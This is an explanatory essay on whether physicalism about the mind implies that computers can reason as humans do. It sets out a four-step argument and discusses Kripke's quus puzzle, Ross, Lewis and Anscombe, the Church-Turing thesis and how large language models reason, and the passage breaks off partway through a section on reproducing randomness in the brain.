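# Does physicalism about the mind imply that machines can reason as humans do?

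## What does the argument from physicalism to reasoning machines say?

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind is physical, or that physical facts fix it. Many people who hold it conclude that if a brain is a physical thing and can reason, then a machine can, in principle, reason as people do. The idea is much older than the computer. The history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning", a kind of adding and subtracting, and who thought that systems of various physical kinds could do it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a digital computer could think, and philosophers have discussed the question ever since.

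Some convinced physicalists reject the conclusion, and some dualists could accept it, so the dispute is not simply between people who believe in souls and people who don't. Much depends on what one takes a mind to be and on how one understands "machine" and "reason", which people use in more than one sense.

### Views of the mind

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) gives a simple example of reasoning that can illustrate all the views. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. She concludes that the streets are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly.

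For a physicalist, everything in this episode is physical. The capacities to think, feel, speak and reason are physical capacities, according to the entry on physicalism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and the makeup of brains, bodies and physical surroundings determines them. This claim about what people are leaves open how best to study them, so a physicalist need not expect neuroscience to replace psychology.

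Dualism is the view that the mind, or some feature of it, is not physical. On the traditional version, a person is a physical body together with an immaterial mind, and the immaterial mind works out that the streets must be wet. Other dualists think that only conscious experience is not physical. They may agree that the woman's reasoning is entirely physical and deny only that what it feels like to her is physical.

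Identity theory is a form of physicalism on which each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The stock example is pain, which on a simple identity theory is identical to the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals. By the same logic, the woman's belief that it rained is some type of neural state, and a creature with nothing like neurons could not share it.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For example, a weather report tends to cause the belief that it is going to rain, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make a person pick up an umbrella. Someone who enjoys getting wet can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home, so the definition has to mention the other mental states with which the belief interacts, but it doesn't mention neurons. Functionalists therefore accept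 multiple realisability, the claim that the same kind of mental state can occur in different materials. The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated this claim with octopuses and with imaginary Martians whose bodies contain silicon. A functionalist need not be a physicalist, because a non-physical state with the right causes and effects would also be a belief about rain.

Computationalism is the view that computations in the brain explain mental abilities. On one version, the woman's brain holds symbol structures that stand for "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet". It also has a mechanical rule that produces "Q" from any two structures of the form "P" and "if P then Q". The rule responds only to form, so it would work just as well on sentences about chairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that computationalists mean this literally,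 but they need not think the brain is a general-purpose computer that someone could program. A pocket calculator also computes, and most calculators can't be programmed by their owners. Computationalists are often functionalists too, but Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the computational view, pointed out that one can hold that mental processes are computations without holding that function defines a mental state.

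The best figures on how many philosophers hold these views come from Bourget and Chalmers (2023), *Philosophers on Philosophy*, which reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Among those who answered the question about the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism and 32.1% accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism. Physicalism therefore had a majority, but one well short of the "near-universal position" that the Open Encyclopedia entry describes in cognitive science and philosophy.

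PhilPapers' *Survey Results* list functionalism only as an answer to a question about consciousness, where it came first with 33.0%, ahead of dualism with 22.0% and identity theory with 13.3%. That question received 1,020 answers, compared with 1,733 for the one about physicalism. The 33% doesn't measure support for functionalism about reasoning, which may well be higher, because a philosopher who is a functionalist about belief and inference but a dualist about experience would probably have chosen "dualism". Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the majority view among philosophers is a guide to the truth.

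### What counts as a machine

The argument is often stated very briefly, and Andy Masley gives a careful version in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. He defines a machine as any physical thing that takes in information, processes it by rules (strict ones or ones that involve chance), and produces outputs that depend on the input. He argues that if physicalism is true, the human brain fits this definition. A machine with all the brain's abilities would then be possible in principle, because the brain already is one.

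Given the definition, the argument is hard to fault, but it shows little. A single example is enough to make "a machine can reason" true, and the example here is the brain, which is where the argument started. A person who is certain that no computer will ever reason could agree with every line. Masley acknowledges this. He adds that the brain need not be a computer, and that mimicking it could take thousands of years and a kind of science that nobody can yet imagine, or could happen tomorrow. The short form does work against someone who holds that AI can never do what a brain does *because* it is a machine, and who means by "machine" only a physical mechanism. If physicalism is true, that reason would count equally against brains.

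In the wide sense of the word, a "machine" is any physical mechanism, including a brain. Most arguments about AI use a narrow sense, a digital computer running a program, and in that sense the inference from physicalism fails. Someone once asked the website AskPhilosophers whether, if computers and human minds are both merely physical, a sufficiently advanced computer could do anything that a human brain could do. The two philosophers who replied, Heck and Rapaport (2013), both said that this does not follow. Heck argued that being physical doesn't make the brain any kind of computer. Rapaport observed that his pencil is physical too and cannot do what his brain can, and that a cat's brain and his own each do things that the other can't. He thought the real question was how much of human cognition is computable, and he was hopeful that all of it is. He based that hope on how much of cognition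 researchers had already shown to be at least partly computable, not on physicalism.

John Searle built his case on the same distinction. His Chinese room is the best-known thought experiment against the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) separates the question whether a machine can think from the question whether one could think "just by virtue of implementing a computer program". He answers yes to the first, since he counts brains as machines, and no to the second. His position leaves room for people to make a thinking machine that is not a digital computer, such as an artificial organ grown from living neurons.

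### What counts as reasoning as humans do

A computer might "reason as humans do" in the sense that it reaches the same results. In 1950, Turing proposed, roughly, that we stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead whether a computer could answer questions so well that an interrogator would take it for a human being. The test doesn't depend on how the computer produces its answers.

Even this undemanding reading is ambiguous, because people do not always reach the results that logic prescribes. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how 25 language models handle "if … then" sentences in four languages, and compared them with an equal number of people for each language. In elementary logic, such a sentence is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. People commonly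 read more into it. Told "if you mow the lawn, you'll get ten dollars", most of us assume that not mowing means no money, though the sentence strictly leaves that open. Some of the models followed the logical rule perfectly and missed this extra meaning. Others departed from the rule but kept to a single interpretation throughout. A machine can evidently give correct answers without giving the answers people give, so anyone who claims that it gets "the same results" has to say which they mean.

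A more demanding reading of "reason as humans do" requires similar inner steps. If one pupil multiplies 17 by 23 to get 391 and another writes 391 from a memorised answer sheet, only the first has done the sum. The philosopher Ned Block argued similarly in 1981 that some possible machines would pass Turing's test without coming close to genuine thought. The difficulty with this reading is saying how similar the steps must be. Requiring a neuron-for-neuron match is too strict, since no two human brains match that closely, but requiring only that both systems turn a question into an answer is too weak. Functionalists look for the right level of similarity between these extremes, in the pattern of causes and effects among a system's states.

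The third reading comes from Boghossian. He uses "inference" to mean reasoning in which a person starts with some beliefs and ends by adding new ones or giving up old ones. It can be quick, as with the wet streets, but the person does it consciously, unlike the automatic processing by which she sees that one object is farther away than another. He holds that this reasoning counts as inference because she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. This requirement, called the taking condition, separates inference from cases where one belief merely causes another. If thinking of rain made the woman think of wet streets only out of habit, she might reach the same true belief without inferring it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls his account agential. Taking is something thinkers do, so it makes sense to hold them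 responsible when they reason badly.

Many philosophers think that this asks too much. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference, and that a theory of inference does not need it. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, describe two rival accounts that require less. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count a step from one mental state to another as an inference if both states have a sentence-like structure, a formal rule in the architecture of the mind covers the step, and nothing else intervenes to cause it. The thinker need not be conscious of the step or endorse it. Cameron Buckner's account is even more permissive. He gives the example of a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, which can kick, but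 these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe prey. On Buckner's account, a lioness makes an inference when she judges that the giraffe in front of her is like the earlier ones.

A machine would have to do very different things to reason, depending on which account is right. Computers can plainly sort new cases by their likeness to old ones, at least in some sense. It is much less clear whether a computer could take one thing to support another, but it would be hasty to rule it out, because Boghossian denies that taking requires a thinker to have thoughts about her own thoughts.

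### The argument in four steps

With the senses of the words apart, the argument about computers looks like this:

1. Human reasoning is physical.
2. A computer can reproduce what the brain does when a person reasons.
3. Whatever reproduces what the brain does when a person reasons is itself reasoning.
4. People can build such a system.

Therefore, people can build a computer that reasons as humans do.

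Physicalism supplies only the first premise. Someone interested just in what is possible in principle can leave out the fourth, and the argument then concludes only that a computer could reason, whether or not anyone ever builds one that does.

Traditional dualists reject premise 1. Dualists who think only experience is non-physical can accept it, unless they also think reasoning requires experience.

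A physicalist can doubt premise 2, because the brain may do something physical that no program can calculate. The Church-Turing thesis does not by itself rule this out, since it concerns what step-by-step methods can calculate. Computationalists have the least reason to doubt the premise, because they hold that the brain reasons by computing.

Physicalists disagree most sharply about premise 3. Functionalists accept it, provided that the computer reproduces the right organisation, and they often argue for it by imagining a brain in which silicon chips replace the neurons one at a time. Strict identity theorists reject it because they identify mental states with neural states, which a computer lacks. Biological naturalists such as Searle also reject it, because they hold that minds are physical but depend on properties of living brains or bodies that a program lacks. Those who accept the taking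 condition could accept or reject premise 3, depending on what they think taking requires.

Premise 4 is a claim about engineering, and a person can accept the other three premises and still doubt it. Building a computer that reproduces a brain's reasoning might require more detail about the brain than anyone can collect, or a training method that nobody finds.

The argument works only if "reproduce" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Suppose it means only calculating what the brain would do next. Premise 2 is then a weaker claim, but premise 3 is a bold one. Philosophers often point out that a computer simulation of the weather represents a storm without producing any rain, so premise 3 would require that a good enough simulation of reasoning, unlike one of rain, actually reasons. If "reproduce" instead means having the same causal organisation or the same causal powers, premise 3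 is easier to believe but premise 2 is harder.

Which premise matters most also depends on what "reason" means. If reasoning as humans do is just reaching the same results, then premise 3 is close to true by definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether a computer can reach those results. If reasoning must meet the taking condition, a computer might match every human answer and the main question would still be open.

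### The separate claim about today's machines

None of the four premises refers to any existing system. The claim that today's machines already reason is a further one, and it mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A large language model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to calculate how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The largest models have a trillion parameters or more. In training, the computer goes through vast amounts of existing text, compares the network's prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the network further, for example on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check, until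 it answers questions, solves problems and carries out tasks instead of merely continuing a text. To produce a reply, the computer selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes in this way before its answer. Because each new token depends on the text before it, later steps can use earlier results, much as a pupil uses results written on scratch paper.

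Engineers call the running of a trained model "inference", but as Gottlieb and colleagues point out, it is an open question whether this is inference in the sense that interests philosophers. By contrast, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats a language model as a rule that assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, and concludes that "reasoning", when researchers apply the word to such models, means nothing other than inference under uncertainty. Redefining the word this way may clarify a technical term, but it can't show whether a model satisfies the taking condition.

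*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) contrasts how people and language models get from smoke to fire. People who see smoke infer fire because they know that fire typically causes smoke. A language model that receives the word "smoke" often outputs "fire" because the two words so frequently occur together, as cause and effect, in its training data. On this description, the model reaches the same result in a different way. The four-step argument has no bearing on whether the description is accurate for the most capable models, which is an empirical question.

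Gottlieb and colleagues keep the two questions separate. They suspect that machines can think, at least in principle, but argue that large language models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association, without making inferences. Conversely, someone who believes in immaterial souls, and so rejects the first premise, might still say that a chatbot reasons, meaning only that it gets the answers a reasoning person would get.

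## Is reasoning something no physical process can do?

The usual case for the first premise of the four-step argument, that human reasoning is physical, rests on causes and effects. Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol all impair reasoning. Reasoning also affects how people move. The woman who concludes that the streets are wet reaches for a different pair of shoes. Suppose physiologists could trace that movement back through her muscles and nerves to events in her brain without finding a gap. Then her conclusion was one of those physical events, or something they determined, or it made no difference to which shoes she picked up, which hardly anyone wants to say.

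The philosopher James Ross still thought the premise false. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, allows that people may need brains and senses to think, but argues that some thinking is too definite to be wholly physical. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument at length and reduces it to two claims: that formal thinking is always determinate and that physical processes never are. If both are true, formal thinking is not a physical process.

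"Formal thinking" means arithmetic, logic and the like. Ross found his point easiest to prove for this kind of thinking, but he believed it held for all thought. Thinking is "determinate" if there is a fact about which rule the thinker is following, and that fact excludes every incompatible rule. This is unrelated to determinism, the idea that earlier events settle later ones.

### Plus and quus

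The inference about the streets has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", which logicians call modus ponens. An inference of that form can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever P and Q are. But this guarantee applies to the woman's reasoning only if it really has that form. If her reasoning were somehow halfway between modus ponens and a pattern that sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion, it wouldn't be valid.

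Arithmetic is similar. A child who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22, and the right total for any other pair, including numbers too long to say. She can make mistakes, but a mistake in adding is different from a bad guess. Ross mentions a device that fetches each answer in a sealed envelope. Like the pupil with the memorised answer sheet, it could get every sum right without adding anything.

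To show that no physical process is this definite, Ross borrowed an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke had published in 1982, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke invented a function called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 2 quus 2 is 4 and 52 quus 3 is 55, just as with plus, but 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125. If an adding machine has only ever handled numbers below 57, its whole record fits both functions. If someone then enters 68 and 57, the display will presumably show 125, but that is evidence only against Kripke's version of quus. Another version starts to differ from addition at a billion, and another at a number so long that the machine will wear out before anyone can finish entering it. Ross also describes a function that gives the correct sum until 10⁴⁰ years have passed and the sum plus one after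 that, so no output within the expected life of the universe would distinguish it from addition.

Feser explains, following Kripke, that we cannot determine which function a machine computes by studying its gears. An engineer who studied them could predict what the display will show, including what will happen when a tooth wears down. But suppose a worn tooth one day makes the machine show 5 for 68 and 57. It might be a broken adding machine or a quus machine that is working correctly. To decide which, we would already have to know which function it was computing before the tooth wore down, so in practice we ask whoever designed it.

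Kripke used the example to raise a sceptical doubt about whether there is any fact as to which function anyone or anything computes. Ross concluded instead that a machine never adds, because a process that fits two incompatible functions equally well carries out neither. He says the machine "adds the way puppets walk". In his view, it simulates addition without performing it, and we call this "adding" because the results are so reliable.

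The argument threatens both main physicalist theories of mind. If addition were identical with the turning of certain gears, an electronic calculator could not add. Functionalists avoid this problem by saying that addition is a pattern that gears and circuits can share. But according to Ross, the physical facts don't settle whether a system has that pattern.

### Do people only simulate adding too?

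A brain is finite and wears out, just as an adding machine does, and Kripke himself aimed the puzzle at people. His sceptic asks how you know that you have always meant plus by "plus" and not quus. Remembering that you told yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by those words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants you perfect access to every relevant fact about your mind and behaviour, and still finds no fact that singles out plus.

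Ross argues against concluding that people don't really add either. He thinks the consequences would be extreme. If people only ever approximate modus ponens, none of their arguments is valid, including any argument for this conclusion, and nobody has ever done any mathematics. He also thinks the conclusion defeats itself. To deny that people ever add, someone must have a definite idea of adding, as opposed to quadding, and having that idea is already thinking as determinate as the adding they deny.

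This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all thought is indeterminate, but it doesn't address a physicalist who agrees that people really add and holds that physical facts about them make this true. The case against that physicalist depends entirely on the claim that physical processes are indeterminate.

Ross also needs to explain how people escape Kripke's sceptic if machines can't. Feser offers an explanation that separates concepts from words and mental images. A mental picture of a polygon with 1,000 sides would do equally well for one with 1,002 sides, or for a circle, yet you know exactly which figure you are thinking about. Pictures and sentences could have meant something other than what they do, but Feser says a thought just *is* its meaning, so the sceptic can't argue that the same thought could have meant something else.

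Kripke had considered a similar idea, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state which nothing else explains, and found it desperate because it left the state completely mysterious. Feser answers that a mystery is better than an incoherence. Perhaps it is, but people who aren't dualists can give the same answer, and many philosophers who think that nobody can explain meaning in other terms aren't dualists. A physicalist who takes this view would have to add that the physical facts fix what a person means, even though nobody can work it out from those facts.

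### What might fix the rule

Critics of Ross often object that the quus example only shows a limit on what observers can find out. Dillard raised this objection in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and later supported it with a comparison from biology, which Feser describes in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017). In mitosis, a dividing cell passes on an exact copy of its chromosomes. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces a different set of chromosomes. Whatever a cell has done so far fits both descriptions. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about which process the cell is undergoing, or that cell division is immaterial.

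Feser replies that mitosis doesn't mean anything, whereas Ross's argument is about the meaning of thoughts. But that narrows the argument, since Ross also applied it to falling objects, saying that whatever formula fits the fall, some incompatible formula fits it just as well. Ross's article has a better reply. He accepts that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, but says that their descriptions include the kind of matter they are made of. Mitosis could be definite in that way, but addition can't be, because it isn't tied to any particular material.

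The physicist Robert Oerter made the same objection in an exchange of blog posts with Feser. He argued that we can't tell from a handful of outputs which function a machine computes, but a complete physical description would settle what it would display for every input, including inputs nobody will ever try, and would account for burnt-out wires. On his view, Ross had mistaken our not knowing which function the machine computes for there being no fact about it. Oerter also asked why Hilda, an imaginary woman who can add, should be exempt from an argument that applies to a computer. Feser answered that the argument would count against Hilda's adding only if she were purely physical, which is the point in dispute.

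Feser is right about Hilda, but that doesn't refute the appeal to a complete description. The worn gear tooth is a better objection to it. A complete description would specify what the machine will do, but not when it will be doing it *wrong*. If we identify the machine's function with whatever it would actually display, it can never malfunction. And since every real machine has limits and eventually breaks, no machine would then compute addition.

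Much of the debate since Kripke has been about dispositions, which are facts about what a thing would do in given circumstances. Sugar is disposed to dissolve even if it never meets water. On the simplest account, a person means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 because he regularly forgets to carry. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if his dispositions define what he means, he is correctly computing some other function. Some numbers are also so long that a person would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to add them.

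Simon Blackburn, who defends dispositions, points out that a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to give sums for numbers she will never reach. Boghossian objects that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person would need a vastly bigger brain to add the longest numbers. With a brain the size of the universe, she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but we don't credit her with that potential.

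Physical laws alone can't determine what a machine would do if it kept working normally, because we have to know which function it computes before we can say what "normally" means. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, illustrates this with a wire that passes on as many voltage pulses as it receives, up to ten, and gives no output if it receives more. The computer scientist Edward Stabler had said that such a wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged, because it would return them all if it operated normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz imagines people on another planet whose mathematics favours "quidentity", a function that returns small numbers unchanged and gives zero for larger ones. They would judge the same wire to be a good quidentity device and would take its lack of output above ten pulses as normal operation.

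Dillard also suggested that other people might supply the standard, so that a person counts as adding as long as her answers don't strike others as bizarre. Feser gives two counterexamples. Many people will accept "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid, since a burst pipe could have wet them. Beginning students balk at "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue", which is valid. A defender could appeal to trained logicians instead of people in general, but would then have to say what makes the logicians right.

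Kripke thought that the designer's intentions determine which function an artefact computes. This works for a pocket calculator and explains why a wrong answer counts as a fault. But it doesn't explain what makes the designer's own thought a thought about addition, and brains have no designer in the ordinary sense.

Evolution might take the designer's place. Hearts evolved to pump, so a heart that fails to pump is a bad heart, and biological function at least allows for error. Feser replies with an example from Hilary Putnam. Suppose a structure in a dog's brain evolved because it helped dogs to get meat. Fresh meat, canned meat and a vegetable protein that tastes the same would all satisfy the dog, so nothing in the structure's evolution makes it stand for meat in particular.

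Ruth Millikan replied to Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), using the example of male hoverflies, which set off on a course to intercept passing females. Their ancestors mated because they followed a certain rule for turning. A quus-like rule, with an exception for a case that no hoverfly ever met, fits the same history, but the exception does not help explain why the ancestors succeeded. Millikan concluded that the flies have the function of following the simple rule. This is the most promising of the physical proposals, because it gives a reason to prefer one rule to others that fit the same history and still allows a fly to get the rule wrong. But our ancestors did not survive by adding forty-digit numbers, so Millikan's followers need a further account of how a skill learned at school comes to have a function of its own.

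No physical account of rule-following has won general acceptance, and physicalists should admit that this is a real gap in their view. But Ross needs the stronger claim that no such account is possible. His main argument is that nothing physical can settle infinitely many cases that never occur. Yet he holds that the child's thought settles them all when she adds 11 and 11, even though it lasts only a second or two. He is sure of this because she really adds, but he doesn't explain how her thought settles them. Without an explanation, it is hard to be confident that no brain state could do the same.

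### The argument from reason

An older line of thought starts from why people believe what they do. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates complains about thinkers who would explain his sitting in prison by his bones and sinews and leave out his judgment that it was right to stay. According to Poznański and Urbaniak (2025), the philosopher Charles Taliaferro has recently defended the dialogue's "argument from reason" against current forms of naturalism.

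The best-known modern version of this argument is in C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* (1947). Suppose a man thinks a black dog is dangerous only because another black dog bit him when he was a child. Once we learn this, we stop treating his opinion as evidence about the dog. Lewis argued that if nature is all there is, every belief can be completely explained in this way, by causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Nobody would then hold any belief for good reasons, including the belief that nature is all there is.

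Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, replied to Lewis at the university's Socratic Club in February 1948. She pointed out that he had failed to distinguish irrational causes from non-rational ones. Learning that a belief came from a phobia discredits it because we know that phobias often mislead people, but learning that it came from events in neurons does not, since such events might produce true and false beliefs alike.

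She also argued that "Why do you believe that?" can be two different questions. Someone who asks the woman why she believes the streets are wet may want her grounds, and the answer is that it rained. Or he may want to know what caused the belief, and the answer may mention her brain. A complete physiological account of the causes would not show that her grounds were bad or that she had none.

Lewis took the criticism seriously and rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition. He now argued that grounds for a belief can exist without being the reason anyone holds it. For the woman to have reasoned, her grounds must have affected what she believes, and must have done so because she saw that they were grounds. This is very close to Boghossian's taking condition.

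Victor Reppert, who developed the argument in *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003), gives a good example of what Anscombe's distinction leaves out. He imagines a man who chooses all his opinions by rolling dice and then works out brilliant arguments for them. We wouldn't call this man rational, because the grounds he gives are not why he holds his opinions.

A physicalist can accept this and still deny that reasons compete with physical causes. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reasons for acting are among the causes of her action, and her reasons for a belief may likewise be among its causes. If the woman's belief that it rained is a state of her brain, then that state helped to cause her conclusion, and she wouldn't have drawn it otherwise. The man with the dice, by contrast, would have held his opinions whatever his arguments were.

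Reppert would ask whether the brain state has its effects partly because it *means* that it rained, or only because of its chemistry. Computationalists answer that the brain's mechanisms respond to the form of a state, and that form and meaning correspond closely enough for true beliefs to lead to other true beliefs. But this answer requires an account of what makes a mechanism follow modus ponens rather than some quus-like rule. At that point, the argument from reason depends on the same question as Ross's argument.

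Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, makes a related case about language models and extends it to all physical systems that adapt, including brains. A model trained on good arguments may pick up modus ponens, but it would have picked up a fallacy if trained the same way on bad ones, and retraining it on fallacies would make it drop the correct rule. Menuge compares the model to a broken clock that happens to show the right time. By contrast, a student who has followed the proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood won't give it up even after months of hearing bad arguments.

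The comparison is unfair because retraining changes the network's parameters, which is more like altering the student's brain than talking to her. There is little reason to expect her insight to survive that. A person who had encountered only bad arguments might also have learned bad rules.

### Dualists who accept reasoning machines

If human reasoning is not wholly physical, the four-step argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Feser's full version of Ross's argument needs the extra premise that machines are purely physical. He says both sides accept this premise, but some dualists have reason not to. A human being has a physical body and, if Ross is right, a power of thought that is more than physical. To rule out machine reasoning, one would have to show that a computer could not have such a power too. Feser, who follows Aristotle, holds that a computer is an artefact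 whose functions come from outside it, unlike those of a living thing, but a dualist need not share that view of nature.

David Chalmers is a dualist about conscious experience, but his view allows that machines could reason. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he defended what he calls "naturalistic dualism", as Ramos-Díaz notes, and argued that laws of nature connect experience with the way a system is organised, whatever its material. He supported this by imagining silicon chips in place of neurons. On this view, a computer with the right organisation would have a mind, including experience. Reasoning is less of an obstacle than experience, because Chalmers thinks that functions can explain abilities such as learning and problem-solving but can't explain experience. In his 2023 lecture "Can a Large Language Model Think?", published as *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024),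 he considered whether thinking requires senses.

Even belief in an immortal soul doesn't rule out a thinking machine. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that God has given souls to people but not to machines, and that only a soul can think. He replied that this limits what God can do. If God can give a soul to a child, he argued, God could give one to a machine, and the engineers who built it would no more usurp God's power than parents do.

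## If the brain is physical, can a computer reproduce what it does?

The second premise of the four-step argument is that a computer can reproduce what the brain does when a person reasons. The Church-Turing thesis, as we now call it, is very well supported, but it does not address this premise. Many philosophers and scientists have nevertheless written as though Turing established the premise with that thesis in 1936.

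### What the thesis covers

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing was trying to show that no routine method could tell, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula was provable. To show that no method would work, he first had to pin down what a method was. Logicians use the term "effective method", and Jack Copeland gives four conditions for one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*:

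- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake.
- A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil.
- It requires no insight or ingenuity.

Long multiplication meets all four. Working out which of two witnesses is lying usually doesn't.

Turing replaced this informal idea with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step the head reads the symbol on one square. The machine then writes a symbol, moves the head one square left or right, changes state or halts, depending on that symbol and its current state. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the program of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary digital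 computers are universal in this sense.

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim independently. Logicians accept it because a Turing machine has been able to match every effective method that anyone has examined, and because several very different definitions of calculation all turned out to pick out the same functions. (A function here is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, such as each number with its square.)

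The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can do by rote. It implies nothing about brains or other physical systems unless someone first shows that they work by effective methods.

### The Church-Turing fallacy

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, both physicalists, overlooked this in a 1990 *Scientific American* article. They wrote that, according to Turing's results, a standard digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function".

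Turing's results imply that there are clearly defined functions that no Turing machine can compute. One example is the halting function. Some Turing machines eventually halt and others run forever. If we number all the possible machines, the halting function h(n) is 1 if machine number n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

The usual proof deals with a close variant of h. If someone had a program that could always determine whether a given program would halt on a given input, she could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text. If so, Contrary runs forever, and if not, Contrary halts. Contrary would therefore halt on its own text if and only if it ran forever on it. That is impossible, so the first program can't exist.

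Most functions, like the halting function, have no program that computes them. One can list all possible programs as the first, the second, the third and so on, but there are too many functions to list this way.

Copeland coined the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the Churchlands' kind of mistake. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, describes it as the assumption that if the mind is a mechanism, Church's or Turing's work shows that it computes, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate it. Searle made the same mistake, even though he denied that running a program is enough for thought. He wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis makes it trivially true that a digital computer could simulate the brain.

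*Turing* (2002), in The Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, objects that Copeland's reading of the history overlooks Church's own account of computability, which Church assumed to cover all finitely defined machines. But Church did not prove this, and even if he was right, someone would still have to show that a brain is a machine of that kind.

### Two claims about physical systems

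To conclude that a computer can reproduce what the brain does because the brain is physical, we need a thesis about physical systems in general. The usual one is the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute what physical systems do. Piccinini found that people use this name for two quite different claims.

He calls the first one modest. It is the claim, limited to physical systems that compute, that a Turing machine can compute any function they can. A hypercomputer, a machine that computes something no Turing machine can, would refute it. Hypercomputers are easy to describe on paper. One example is a Turing machine that takes one second for its first step and half as long for each new step as for the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find h(n), it writes down 0 and then imitates machine n step by step, changing the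 0 to a 1 if machine n halts. After two seconds the right answer is on the tape.

We don't know whether the laws of physics allow anything like this. Copeland argued in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that nothing we know rules out the brain being such a machine. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think the brain is one. The designs physicists have discussed depend on things like unusually curved spacetime, and Piccinini sees little reason to think neurons have access to them. He later argued in *Deflating Hypercomputation* that none of the proposed devices would count as a computer, because nobody could use one to obtain the values of a function.

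The modest thesis is therefore quite plausible. But it applies to the brain only if the brain computes, which is what computationalists are trying to show. Stomachs digest food without computing anything, and Piccinini thinks we need research on the brain to find out whether it is different.

The second claim, which Piccinini calls bold, covers every physical system, whether or not it computes. Together with physicalism, it would give us the second premise directly. He has three objections to it:

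- A truly random process is a counterexample. A Turing machine's program and input fix everything it does, so it can't reproduce a random series of events.
- Physicists normally describe the world with continuous quantities, such as voltage. A voltage has more possible exact values than there are finite strings of symbols, so for most values nobody could even write the input on the tape.
- If the bold thesis were true, it would make computationalism trivial. Stomachs and storms would "compute" just as much as brains do, so computation couldn't explain what is special about minds.

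The last objection matters to a computationalist, who wants to know why brains can think and stomachs can't. Someone who only wants a computer to reproduce what the brain does can accept a thesis that also applies to stomachs.

### How close does the copy have to be?

The other two objections count against an exact copy, and the four-step argument may not need one.

To reproduce any randomness in the brain, engineers can attach a source of random numbers to a computer, such as a detector next to a radioactive sample. The computer wouldn't produce the same random events as a particular brain, but it could produce events with the same probabilities. That seems to be enough. If chance plays a part in thinking, the woman who worked out that the streets were wet might have thought of something else instead and been no less capable of reasoning.

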